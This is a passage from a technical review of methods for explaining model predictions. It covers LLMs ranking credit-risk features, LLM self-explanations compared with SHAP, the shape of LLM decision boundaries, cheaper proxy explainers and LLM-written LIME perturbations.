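In the first experiment, the prompt contained the reference ranking, and the LLM only had to copy the names in order. The instructions forbade reordering them "based on feature meaning or credit-risk knowledge". Across 500 loans, two models and three LLMs, the 3,000 outputs contained one error, a feature name in which Claude wrote "Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years". An LLM can therefore pass on a ranking that another method has computed. The experiment did not test whether an LLM could work out the ranking itself or notice a false one.

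In the second experiment, the LLM was given the borrower's 24 values and the predicted probability of default, but no perturbations, coefficients or other outputs of the prediction model. It was addressed as an expert credit risk analyst and asked which features most likely contributed to the prediction. One version of the prompt also included the training loans with the highest and lowest predicted risk as solved examples, each with its correct top features.

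Each score is the average share of the reference's top four features that the LLM also listed. Four features picked at random from 24 would score 4/24, or about 0.167, on average.

| LLM | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.199 | 0.515 | 0.214 | 0.383 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.064 | 0.415 | 0.233 | 0.321 |
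| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.067 | 0.182 | 0.102 | 0.204 |

Without examples, no explainer could reliably do well on this task. Suppose two lenders' models both give a borrower a 20% risk of default, one mainly because of income and the other mainly because of the loan's purpose. If both are logistic regressions, the prompts are identical word for word. At temperature 0 the LLM should give nearly the same answer to each, so it cannot be right about both. These scores measure how closely the LLM's prior assumptions about credit match the model being explained.

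Two solved examples helped, especially for the logistic regression, but they may mainly have shown the LLM which features tend to be in the top four. For the safest loan, the correct four are annual income, the highest and lowest credit scores, and the loan's sub-grade. Geng and colleagues print a full reference ranking for another loan, apparently also from the logistic regression, and it has the same top four. An LLM that copied these features from an example would score 100% on the safest loan without calculating anything. Geng and colleagues do not report how well such copying would score, so it is unclear how much of the 0.515 required more than copying.

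GPT-4-turbo with two examples had the best average, but it named all four correct features for only 13 of the 500 loans under logistic regression and 3 of the 500 under XGBoost. A lender relying on these lists would nearly always give at least one reason that is not among the loan model's top four features.

Asking for all 24 features in order gave similar results. Gemini never returned a complete list. With two examples, GPT-4-turbo's first five features for the logistic regression had an overlap of 0.609 with the reference's first five, compared with 0.208 expected by chance. The order was less accurate, with Kendall's τ below 0.4 in every condition.

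### Prior knowledge as a source of rankings

The scores of 0.064 and 0.067 are well below chance. A random list of four features would miss every correct feature for 46% of loans, but Claude's lists did so for 76% and Gemini's for 73%. Scores this low must have a systematic cause, most likely that these LLMs kept choosing the same plausible features, which this logistic regression did not rank highly.

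Claude's complete rankings support this. When Claude was given no examples, its top ten features overlapped the reference's top ten by 0.537, somewhat better than the 0.417 expected by chance. But it tended to reverse the order of the features the two lists shared (τ = −0.238).

Geng and colleagues also attribute the rankings to general expectations about credit. They suggest that XGBoost, the more accurate model, may match those expectations better. But the two references describe different models and also measure contributions from different baselines, zero for coefficient times value and an average prediction for SHAP. This difference in baseline alone could move some features in or out of the top four. GPT-4-turbo's score barely changed between the models, and Gemini stayed below chance on both.

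Some features also overlap so much that ranking them against each other means little. In the data Geng and colleagues print for five borrowers, each borrower's highest credit score is exactly four points above the lowest. If that gap is the same for every borrower, only the sum of the two scores' per-point weights affects how a linear model's predictions vary. Weights of 2 and 0 then predict exactly as well as 1 and 1, once the model's constant term is adjusted. The two scores take first and second place in the printed ranking, so an analyst or LLM that named the credit score once and then gave other reasons would lose a point for a sensible answer.

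The same ranking shows how common sense about lending can mislead. The borrower's region comes eighth and the state tenth, ahead of the debt-to-income ratio (eleventh) and the interest rate (seventeenth). Someone guessing from general knowledge would be unlikely to rank the region above the interest rate. An explanation is most useful when a model departs from common sense in this way, which is also when prior knowledge is least reliable.

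An LLM that explains a model from general knowledge can even get the direction of a feature's effect wrong. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) trained LightGBM, another tree-based method, on LendingClub data. In that model, a higher interest rate went with a higher predicted chance of repayment. Most people would expect the opposite, because lenders charge risky borrowers more. The reversal may be due to the loan's grade and sub-grade, which were also in the model and already reflect much of that risk. Three LLMs that made their own predictions from the same features all treated a higher rate as a bad sign. An LLM explaining LightGBM from general knowledge would probably do the same and be wrong.

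Kroeger and colleagues avoided this problem by using letters as feature names, so GPT-4's rankings had to come from the numbers in the prompt or from biases such as favouring alphabetical order. Geng and colleagues object that letters are unrealistic because the features in real explanations have meanings. Their objection is reasonable if the aim is to predict how an LLM will perform in a bank, but it does not help to find out what the LLM bases its ranking on.

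When perturbations are few or noisy, a sensible prior expectation about which features matter can improve an LLM's estimate, as it can in ordinary statistics. But you can't tell from a ranked list how much came from the evidence and how much from expectation. One could test this by giving an LLM the same perturbations three times: with the true feature names, with letters instead of names, and with the true names swapped between features. If the ranking follows the swapped names instead of the numbers, the LLM is relying on what the names suggest. Geng and colleagues propose related tests for future work, in which the prompt contains a shuffled ranking or decoy features.

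### LLMs explaining their own predictions

One might expect an LLM to know more about its own predictions than about another model's. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* with four open LLMs of 3 to 9 billion parameters, each of which explained its own predictions.

AlMarri and colleagues used the LLM as the model to be explained, giving it one row of data with feature names and values and asking for a probability. It predicted whether a Polish company goes bankrupt, whether a borrower repays a loan, and whether a Hong Kong finance worker's licence lapses. AlMarri and colleagues computed SHAP values for 250 rows per task. By their count, this takes about 440 calls to the LLM per row on the loan task.

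The same LLM was also the explainer. It was given only the task and the name of one feature, without the row, its own prediction or any perturbations. It classified the feature's expected impact as positive, neutral or negative, but did not rank the features. With a second version of the prompt, it also wrote a short rationale.

To get a direction from the SHAP values, AlMarri and colleagues correlated each numerical feature's SHAP values with its actual values. A correlation above 0.1 counts as positive, below −0.1 as negative, and anything between as neutral. The table gives the share of features on which the LLM's stated direction matched, first without and then with a rationale:

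| LLM | Bankruptcy (20 features) | Loan repayment (12) | Licence expiry (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% / 65.0% | 66.7% / 66.7% | 33.3% / 40.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.0% / 30.0% | 41.7% / 58.3% | 60.0% / 53.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.0% / 30.0% | 33.3% / 25.0% | 26.7% / 33.3% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 35.0% / 20.0% | 25.0% / 58.3% | 26.7% / 33.3% |

Over all tasks and LLMs, the stated directions matched for 69 of 188 features (37%) without a rationale and for 78 (41%) with one, compared with the 33% expected from guessing at random among three answers. AlMarri and colleagues call the improvement from rationales consistent. Every LLM's average rose, but among the twelve individual pairs, seven went up, four went down and one stayed the same.

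They suggest that the answers come from associations with words in the feature names, such as "cash" or "profit", and recommend replacing the names with neutral labels. For Qwen's most important bankruptcy feature, and for Mistral's, the LLM's answer was "positive", but the SHAP values fell steeply as the feature rose.

The prompt's wording may have caused some of the mismatches. It asks what impact a feature will have "on the classification task", and an LLM could take "positive" to mean that the feature raises the probability of the positive class, that it is good for the company, or that it is useful for classification. In the bankruptcy task the positive class is going bankrupt, so the first two readings give opposite answers. In the loan task the positive class is repayment, so they give the same answer. With rationales, average agreement was 52% on loans, 36% on bankruptcies and 40%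 on licences, where the positive class is again the bad outcome. This pattern is only suggestive with so few features, but a clearer question would be easy to test.

The correlation is also a doubtful way to determine a feature's direction, because it assumes that the feature's effect is roughly linear. If an LLM's predicted risk is high at both extremes of a feature and low in the middle, the correlation can be close to zero, and the feature then counts as neutral even if it strongly affects the prediction. A feature with a tiny effect that always points the same way counts as positive or negative, because correlation ignores effect size.

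AlMarri and colleagues' loan-default study, published two months earlier, had milder results. It compared how three LLMs (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B) said two features affected their predictions with the directions shown in SHAP plots. All three LLMs said that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, and the SHAP values agreed except for Gemma, where a high ratio raised the predicted chance of repayment. For the other feature, sub-grade, the stated and SHAP directions matched for all three. One mismatch in six comparisons is weak support for the abstract's statement that self-explanations "often fail to align" with SHAP.

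The two studies are also not fully independent, because they have the same six authors and both test Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B on the same public loan dataset. Two familiar indicators of credit risk are probably easier than the other features, which would fit Qwen's low score on the twelve loan features. All the LLMs are small and date from 2024, so the results provide little evidence on whether current LLMs describe their own predictions more accurately.

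### Whether SHAP can serve as the reference

One could defend the LLMs by pointing out that SHAP values are not ground truth about a model either. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee define the family of methods that includes SHAP by a linear formula, in which each feature is either present or absent and adds a fixed amount when present. If features interact in the explained model, no such formula can reproduce the model's output for every combination of features.

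The "not bad" example shows what gets lost. The hypothetical sentiment model gave an empty text 0.5, "not" 0.4, "bad" 0.1 and "not bad" 0.7. To get the SHAP value of each word, we average its effect when added first and when added second:

- "not": (0.4 − 0.5) and (0.7 − 0.1) average to 0.25.
- "bad": (0.1 − 0.5) and (0.7 − 0.4) average to −0.05.

The two SHAP values add up to 0.2, the difference between 0.7 and 0.5, as they should. The value for "bad" is negative, but deleting "bad" from "not bad" lowers the score by 0.3. An LLM explanation that "bad" raises the score here would disagree with SHAP but correctly describe the effect of deleting the word.

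Other additive methods would divide the interaction differently. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) compared four such methods, including a version of Shapley values for whole datasets, and found that they treat the non-additive parts of a model differently. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) recommends reporting local interactions alongside the individual effects, but its method for finding interactions also reported some in additive models, which have none.

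In *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues distinguish methods that fit a simple model around the input from methods that divide a prediction among its features. SHAP belongs to the second group. An LLM asked what would change a prediction may give an answer of the first kind, in which case comparing it with SHAP judges it against a different kind of explanation.

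The reply does not apply to the results on linear additive models, where the reference comes from the model's own formula. It also does not help the LLMs on Geng and colleagues' logistic regression, where they scored lowest (0.064 and 0.067), because the log-odds contain no interactions. The choice of baseline and the overlapping features do weaken the reference in that experiment, however. For XGBoost the reply is fair, because some of the disagreement may come from how SHAP divides interactions, but an LLM that has seen no outputs for changed inputs could not have detected those interactions anyway.

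The reply matters most for the self-explanations, because no one knows in advance whether an LLM's predictions are additive. AlMarri and colleagues also estimated each SHAP value from only four random orders of the features and five background points, which adds error. Neither problem is likely to turn a clear upward trend into a steep downward one, but either could easily change the label of a feature whose correlation is near 0.1.

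A simpler test, without SHAP, would be to raise one feature in a row, hold the others fixed, and check whether the LLM's probability moves in the direction the LLM gave. The result might still depend on the row and the size of the change. An LLM can give one correct direction for a feature only if its output always rises or always falls with that feature across the rows it is asked about.

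## The shape of an LLM's own decision boundary

Whether a linear surrogate suits an LLM depends on the shape of the LLM's decision boundary. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines this boundary as the set of prompts for which the two most likely outputs are equally likely. With two possible labels, this is the 50% line. With free text, the boundary is very hard to locate, because an 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model has about 10^169,790 possible outputs. Liang and colleagues therefore sample outputs and compare the two most likely ones in the sample. They report that 10,000 samples per prompt keep the error in the squared log-probability gap below 64 with 90% confidence. That error is still large enough that, for a prompt exactly on the boundary, it would allow an estimate that one output is nearly 3,000 times as likely as the other. Studies of the boundary's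 shape have mostly used tasks with a few fixed labels.

### Boundaries drawn on a grid

In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhao, Nguyen and Grover drew the decision boundaries of LLMs that classify points in a plane. They gave each model pairs of numbers labelled "Foo" or "Bar", then asked it to label a new pair. They repeated this for every point on a 50 × 50 grid, which takes 2,500 queries per picture. The true classes were separated by a straight line or a circle, or formed two interlocking crescents ("moons"). They tested five open models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, as well as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o.

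The LLMs produced fragmented regions, with patches of one label inside the other, even when a straight line separated the classes and the prompt contained 128 examples. A support vector machine produced a smooth boundary on the same task. Test accuracy rose with the number of examples, but Llama-2-7B's regions were still fragmented at 256. Larger models were usually more accurate, but their boundaries were not visibly smoother, and GPT-4o's regions were also fragmented.

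Details unrelated to the task also moved the boundary. Shuffling the same 32 examples changed Llama-3-8B's decision boundary, and swapping the names "Foo" and "Bar" flipped some predictions. Storing Llama-2-7B's weights in 4 bits instead of 8 changed predicted labels mainly where the probability was close to 50%. A feature ranking for an LLM classifier therefore applies only to the exact prompt and model version that produced it.

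Zhao and colleagues made the boundaries smoother by fine-tuning Llama models on 1,000 synthetic classification tasks. Adjusting the attention layers or the input embeddings helped much more than adjusting only the output layer. After fine-tuning on linear tasks alone, Llama-3-8B also had smoother boundaries on nonlinear tasks and on tasks with three or four classes. Fine-tuning on the prompt's own 128 examples did not help. Without any training, adding examples to the prompt at the points where the LLM was least certain gave a smoother boundary than adding random ones.

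Zhao and colleagues judged smoothness by eye. A simple measure would be the share of adjacent grid points with different labels, which is about 1% to 2% for a straight boundary on this grid. They also took the closed models' generated word as the prediction, so some of GPT-4o's specks could be sampling noise if the temperature was above zero. The label maps probably also exaggerate the irregularity of the underlying probabilities, because tiny fluctuations can flip the label where a probability stays near 50% over a wide area. LIME usually fits probabilities, which may be much smoother.

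### What a surrogate returns when the boundary is jagged

A linear fit always returns slopes, even when the model is jagged. C-LIME's slopes are average gradients over the neighbourhood, so irregularities much narrower than the noise mostly cancel out.

Take f = x₁ + 0.1 · sin(50x₂), with class 1 wherever f is positive. The boundary follows the line x₁ = 0 but has waves that repeat every 0.126 along x₂. At the origin, with noise of width s on both features, the fitted slope of x₁ is always 1 and the slope of x₂ is 5 · e^(−1250s²):

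| s | Slope of x₁ | Slope of x₂ | Top feature | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 4.41 | x₂ | 0.99 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 3.03 | x₂ | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.22 | x₁ | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.00 | x₁ | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.00 | x₁ | 0.98 |

As s shrinks to zero, the slopes approach the gradient at the input, a limit that *GLIME* also derives. Here that gradient is (1, 5). As s grows, the surrogate describes only the overall trend and gives x₂ no importance.

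x₂ can affect the output even when its slope is zero. At s = 0.1, noise on x₂ alone moves the output by 0.064 on average, compared with 0.080 for noise on x₁ alone. The ups and downs cancel in the surrogate's slope, whereas the prediction gap (PGI) counts both. Between s ≈ 0.036 and s ≈ 0.080, the surrogate ranks x₁ first but PGI ranks x₂ first, even with unlimited perturbations. With few perturbations, the waves also act like random error in the output. Drawing new perturbations reduces that error, but querying the model again on the same perturbation does not, because the answer is the same each time.

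The surrogate can also look stable when the model's slope is not. Moving x₂ from 0 to 0.063 changes the true slope from 5 to −5 but hardly changes the surrogate at s = 0.1. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for any function with bounded slopes, moving the input a distance d changes C-LIME's explanation by at most d times the steepest slope, divided by 2s. A wider neighbourhood therefore lowers this limit, even if the model's slope changes sharply between nearby inputs.

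Fragments cause a worse problem when the input lies inside one. Suppose an LLM labels x "Bar" but labels 95% of the perturbations around it "Foo". The surrogate mostly fits the surrounding region and will probably predict "Foo" at x too. Its ranking then explains a prediction the LLM did not make. Comparing the surrogate's prediction at x with the LLM's would reveal this without any further LLM queries.

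### From two columns to sixty-four

A newer LLM has more regular decision boundaries in two dimensions. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 sixty labelled points from each of 20 two-dimensional tasks and had it label a 20 × 20 grid. They repeated this ten times with the grid points in a different order and took the majority label for each point. They then looked for classical models that gave the same labels.

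The closest match to Claude was a Gaussian process, which predicts similar outputs for nearby inputs and agreed with Claude on 91.6% of the grid. One-nearest-neighbour, which copies the label of the closest example, agreed on 91.0%. Distance-based methods were also the best matches in a smaller test with Qwen3-235B. For text classification, *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) found that LLMs were on average closer to nearest-neighbour methods than to logistic regression, across six datasets and three LLMs. When the examples in the prompt were less relevant, the LLMs outperformed both, probably by relying on what they had learned in training.

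If an LLM acts like a nearest-neighbour classifier, its boundary is made of short straight pieces. Each piece lies halfway between two examples with different labels, so its direction depends on those two examples. Suppose the true class depends only on x₁, and the two nearest examples are (−0.1, 0.3) in class 0 and (0.1, −0.2) in class 1. They differ by 0.2 in x₁ and 0.5 in x₂, so the boundary between them gives x₂ two and a half times the weight of x₁. A feature ranking that puts x₂ first would therefore be faithful to the model, even though the true class doesn't depend on x₂.

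These straight pieces are also short. With 60 random points in a unit square, the average distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is about 0.065, so noise of width 0.1 would usually cover several pieces. A surrogate would average over their directions, much as it does over the waves.

Two models could agree on 91% of points and still have boundaries that run in different directions near a given input. The disagreements cluster near the boundaries, and 8.4% of 400 grid points is about 34 points, which is similar to the 20 to 40 cells that a single straight boundary passes through on such a grid. The majority vote over ten runs also removes specks, so Claude's boundary on any one run may be rougher than the published picture.

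*Beyond the Vote* (2026) compares the accuracy of LLMs on tabular data with that of a nearest-neighbour vote. It finds that the LLMs' gains largely disappear where the neighbours' labels agree. Where the labels disagree, the LLMs are more accurate than the vote in some cases and less accurate in others. A decision boundary is likely to run through these regions, so a nearest-neighbour model may be least informative about an LLM where a local explanation most depends on it.

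Claude stops resembling classical methods when the data has more columns. Garnelo and Czarnecki replaced the columns of eleven datasets with random weighted sums of them, which let them vary the number of columns while keeping much of the information. As they added columns, the eight classical methods stayed level or improved, but Claude got worse. With about 16 or more columns, it did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common class. They also spread two-dimensional tasks over up to 64 columns, which left the underlying problem unchanged, and Claude's accuracy again fell rapidly.

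Tests ruled out several simpler causes. Claude could find and copy a column containing the answer among 60 others, so it could read the table. Rounding the numbers or asking for fewer predictions at a time made no difference, and moving the classes further apart helped Claude less than it helped any other method. GPT-4's difficulty in ranking features below the top one may be related, but predicting a class and ranking features are different tasks.

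On the original datasets, none of 252 classical models matched more than 64.8% of Claude's predictions. Assuming that Claude guesses the most common class more often as columns are added raised the agreement by at most 0.64 percentage points, though Claude may guess in other ways. These predictions were also single answers at temperature 1 instead of majority votes, so part of the drop from 91% may be variation between runs. Measuring how often Claude gives the same answer when asked twice would give a ceiling for the comparison.

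Low agreement with every classical model means that a user can't assume the LLM behaves like a linear model or any other familiar one, although its boundary may still be flat near a particular input. Nobody can check this by plotting the whole boundary, because a grid with 50 points per axis would need about 10²² queries for 13 features. The neighbourhood also grows with the number of features. With noise of 0.1 on every feature, a typical perturbation is 0.14 from the input with two features and 0.8 with 64, so the boundary has to be flat over a greater distance.

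If an LLM has memorised an input x, it can classify x in a different way from the points around it. Garnelo and Czarnecki removed every example of one class from the prompt and asked for labels of the missing rows. Claude still gave the original labels almost perfectly for the breast-cancer and iris datasets, which it could only have known from training. A small change to the numbers might stop an LLM from recognising a memorised row. The perturbations would then show how it classifies unfamiliar rows rather than how it classified x.

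They also asked Claude to state its rule as a formula, so they could draw the boundary it implied. In six of the twenty planar tasks, the predictions and the stated rule matched the shape of the data. In four, the predictions matched but the rule did not, and in the other ten neither did. Even in two dimensions, Claude's success depended on the task, and its stated rule was an unreliable guide to the boundary. Garnelo works for Fundamental Technologies, and the paper recommends purpose-built tabular models, citing its authors' own model, Nexus. Readers may want an independent replication, especially as nearly all the evidence comes from one LLM.

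### Explaining an expensive LLM through a cheaper one

Testing an LLM's behaviour around an input takes many queries. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimate that explaining 50 GPT-4o predictions with 1,000 perturbations each would cost over $100. They propose running the perturbations through a cheaper proxy LLM and using its explanation for the expensive model. They check a proxy in two stages, because the method works only if the two models have similar boundaries near the input.

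The first stage compares fidelity on a task. Liu and colleagues fit one surrogate to the proxy's outputs and another to the expensive model's outputs, then measure how often each surrogate predicts the expensive model's answers on perturbations. For an input xᵢ, they calculate

dᵢ = (fidelity of the proxy's explanation) − 0.9 · (fidelity of the expensive model's own explanation).

They use only inputs for which both models make the same prediction. After each new input, they update a 95% confidence interval for the average of d. The proxy passes once the whole interval is above zero, and fails if the whole interval is below zero or still includes zero after 50 inputs. Checking the interval repeatedly makes a wrong decision more likely than the nominal 5%, but in their tests at least 94% of the proxies that passed actually met the standard.

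The second stage runs on each new input. If the two models predict the same answer, the user gets the proxy's explanation. Otherwise, the method uses the expensive model.

Neither stage compares the boundaries directly. Suppose one model assigns class 1 when x₁ is positive and another assigns class 1 when x₂ is positive. They agree at (1, 1), although their boundaries are at right angles. The fidelity test should reject a proxy if such mismatches occur at most inputs, but it tests an average and can miss a mismatch at one input.

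Liu and colleagues tested 12 LLMs on seven tasks with LIME and KernelSHAP. They report that the proxy explanations reached over 90% of the fidelity of the expensive model's own explanations. These are the LIME scores for GPT-4o, with Qwen 2.5 7B as the proxy:

| Dataset | GPT-4o's own explanation | Proxy's explanation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 91.7% | 89.6% | 98% |
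| Exam questions (MMLU) | 88.0% | 80.8% | 92% |
| Natural Questions | 97.7% | 89.4% | 92% |
| Full film reviews | 78.4% | 70.9% | 90% |
| Fake news | 84.0% | 78.3% | 93% |
| Web Questions | 90.1% | 84.3% | 94% |

The second column is direct evidence about linearity. GPT-4o's own surrogate predicts the model's answers well on single sentences but misses more than a fifth of them on full reviews. A proxy can be "90% faithful" on full reviews and still miss 29% of the model's answers.

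The ratio also overstates how well the proxy does, because a surrogate with no information about the features can score well by always predicting the most common answer. If that answer were right for 68% of the perturbed reviews, GPT-4o's own explanation would beat this constant guess by 10.4 percentage points and the proxy's would beat it by only 2.9, or 28% as much.

On harder questions, the proxy's explanations are much more faithful when both models give the same answer. For GPT-4o on high-school chemistry, the 7B proxy's fidelity was 58.6% on all questions and 73.4% on those where the models agreed. GPT-4o's own explanations scored 80.4% on all questions, so that figure and the 73.4% cover different inputs. The questions the models agree on may be easier, and GPT-4o's own explanations could also score higher on them.

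The reported cost saving of 90.5% is for GPT-4o and matches the average of Liu and colleagues' results when the proxies run on the user's own hardware and are counted as free. At the listed prices, the best proxies save about 87% on average, or about 75% when they stand in for GPT-4o mini, which is already cheap.

Liu and colleagues ran a practical test that avoids some of the problems with surrogate fidelity. They used the explanations to remove the least important examples from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90% of its performance. Averaged over eight tasks, they could remove 60.5% of the examples with GPT-4o's own explanations, 55.4% with the proxy's and 45.9% at random. They describe the proxy as reaching 91.3% of the performance of GPT-4o's own explanations, but its improvement over random removal was only about 65% as large. The proxy's rankings are still useful and contain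 information about GPT-4o, whatever the shape of its boundary.

### When two explanations agree

Two explanations can agree because they share a simplification. C-LIME and the gradient method SmoothGrad converge to the same slopes for every function, linear or not, if they use the same normal noise. In the example with waves, at s = 0.05, both give x₁ a slope of 1 and x₂ a slope of 0.22, so both rank x₁ first, even though x₂ moves the output more at that width. The linear fit there has an R² of only 0.35.

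Two similar LLMs can produce the same kind of agreement. Suppose both compute the score f = x₁² + x₂² − 1 and predict "outside" when it is positive and "inside" otherwise. The input being explained is the origin, which both classify as "inside". With noise of width 1, each surrogate has slopes of zero and a constant value of 1, so the two explanations are identical and imply that neither feature matters. Both surrogates predict "outside" everywhere, which matches the models on 61% of the perturbations but not on the input itself. The cheaper model would still pass both of Liu and colleagues' stages on such inputs, because the models make the same prediction and their explanations have equal fidelity.

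Liu and colleagues score the proxy's surrogate against the expensive model, which is better than only comparing two feature rankings. But the score required to pass depends on how well the expensive model's own surrogate predicts its answers. If that surrogate predicts only 60% of them, the proxy's surrogate needs to predict only 54%. An absolute minimum, set above the score from always guessing the same answer, would prevent such a low passing score. The first stage already collects the expensive model's answers on the perturbations, so calculating the score for a constant guess would need no further queries.

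## LIME-LLM: perturbed texts written by a language model

The explanation depends on which changed texts the model receives, whether that model is the one being explained or a cheaper proxy. LIME makes these texts by deleting words at random, which produces many broken sentences. LIME-LLM, published in January 2026, has an LLM write fluent texts instead.

### Random deletion

LIME records whether each distinct word of a text is present (1) or absent (0). Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the default procedure for a text with d distinct words. For each of 5,000 perturbations, LIME picks a number from 1 to d uniformly at random and deletes every occurrence of that many distinct words. On average, a perturbation therefore loses about half of the distinct words. The explained model f receives the remaining text, while the linear surrogate receives only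 the ones and zeros.

If a share t of the words is missing, the perturbation has the weight

exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²)), with ν = 0.25 by default.

The weight is about 0.5 when half the words are removed and 0.02 when nine tenths are removed. Because it depends only on t, deleting "not" lowers it by the same small amount as deleting "the".

Mardaoui and Garreau derive the coefficients that LIME approaches as the number of perturbations grows. Their bound on the number needed contains the factor e^(10/ν²), or e^160 at the default width, so it is too large to be useful in practice. But in their experiments, the formulas matched LIME's output at 5,000 perturbations. The formulas imply that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations, and that if a model only detects one word, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and all others 0.

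For a linear model on TF-IDF values (word counts weighted by rarity and scaled to a fixed total length), LIME's coefficient for each word is about 1.36 times the word's contribution. The factor exceeds 1 because deleting words raises the scaled values of those that remain. The factor is the same for every word, so LIME still ranks the words correctly.

Deleting many words at once can also reveal effects that single deletions miss. One of their examples is a model that returns 1 if a review contains either "food" or both "about" and "everything". If all three words are present, deleting any one of them doesn't change the output. For a long review and a very wide kernel, the formulas give a coefficient of about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the other two words.

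### What a linear fit does to "not bad"

Take the earlier sentiment model, but let "not bad" score 0.8 instead of 0.7. An unweighted linear fit to the four possible texts gives this:

| Words left | Model's score | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| not | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Each slope is the average effect of adding the word:

- "not": (0.8 − 0.1) and (0.4 − 0.5) average to 0.3.
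- "bad": (0.8 − 0.4) and (0.1 − 0.5) average to exactly 0.

The surrogate gives "bad" no importance, although adding the word raises the score by 0.4 when "not" is present and lowers it by 0.4 when "not" is absent. The R² is 0.36.

In a long review where only "not" and "bad" affect the score, LIME's coefficients for these words depend on the kernel width. The score is 0.5 − 0.1·not − 0.4·bad + 0.8·not·bad, so by the sum rule we need only the coefficient LIME gives each word for the product not·bad. This coefficient is 0.5 for a very wide kernel, about 0.63 at the default width and close to 1 for a very narrow kernel, according to Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas.

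| Kernel | Slope of "not" | Slope of "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Default | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Very narrow | 0.70 | 0.40 |

With the original score of 0.7, the slope of "bad" would change sign, from −0.05 with a very wide kernel to 0.04 with the default one. Mardaoui and Garreau saw this happen in a real document, where the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at ν ≈ 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

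### Are broken sentences a problem?

Deleting words can produce text such as "movie bad", which is unlike the natural text f learned from. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) object that a model's behaviour on such text depends partly on accidents such as the random seed, whereas people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. They think the usual complaint, that f's output on such text tells us little, needs a better argument, because for one trained model only the input changed, so the input must be why the output changed.

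Their remedy is to train the classifier on both full texts and texts with most words removed, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Only someone who controls the training can do this, so everyone else has to change the perturbations.

In *LLiMe*, Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025) have an LLM generate whole neighbouring sentences, guided by the classifier's predictions. The neighbours can contain words that the input lacks, and they cover every class involved. This addresses another weakness of deletion, which may produce neighbours that nearly all fall in one class.

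### One mask, one text

Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, object that a free paraphrase changes syntax, tone and vocabulary together, so a linear model cannot tell which change moved the output. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a mask that marks each word as kept (1) or open (0).
2. Have the LLM write exactly one text for that mask, leaving the kept words as they are and filling the open slots.
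3. Run f on the text.
4. Fit a weighted linear model to f's outputs, using the masks as inputs.

Each explanation uses 20 texts. The LLM writes half of them with neutral infill, choosing words that fit the context and preserve the predicted class. It writes the other half with boundary infill, choosing words that should push the prediction into another class. The boundary masks tend to cover words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and the prompt tells the LLM not to replace these with synonyms. Otherwise the LLM might replace "terrible" with "poor", which is fluent but leaves the class unchanged.

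Each perturbed text's weight averages two measures of its similarity to the original, one based on shared words and the other on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing meaning. Deleting "the" and deleting "not" can now count as changes of different sizes.

Twenty texts are few for fitting the surrogate. Sentences in SST-2, a film-review dataset, average about 20 tokens, so the surrogate has roughly as many coefficients as data points and depends heavily on the penalty that keeps the coefficients small.

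Fluent text does not make f additive either. Suppose a classifier scores "not bad" at 0.8, "not good" at 0.2, "very bad" at 0.1 and "very good" at 0.9. All four phrases are natural English, and changing either word always changes the class. But replacing "very" with "not" has an average effect of 0 on the score, and replacing "good" with "bad" lowers it by only 0.1 on average, so the linear fit has an R² of 0.02.

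### Tests on three datasets

Mihaila and colleagues explained the predictions of BERT classifiers on 50 correctly classified texts from each of three datasets: SST-2, HateXplain (hateful or offensive posts) and CoLA (ungrammatical sentences). Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the perturbed texts. The researchers compared LIME-LLM with LIME, SHAP, LLiMe and Integrated Gradients, the last of which needs access to the classifier's internals.

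The reference is the set of words that human annotators marked as justifying the label. The table gives ROC-AUC, followed by PR-AUC. ROC-AUC is the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, which is 0.5 for random rankings. PR-AUC is more sensitive to errors at the top of the ranking.

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 / 0.366 | 0.336 / 0.234 | 0.255 / 0.210 |
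| SHAP | 0.529 / 0.455 | 0.521 / 0.415 | 0.544 / 0.393 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 / 0.483 | 0.579 / 0.491 | 0.540 / 0.402 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 / 0.299 | 0.480 / 0.312 | 0.391 / 0.261 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 / 0.425 | 0.627 / 0.485 | 0.598 / 0.457 |

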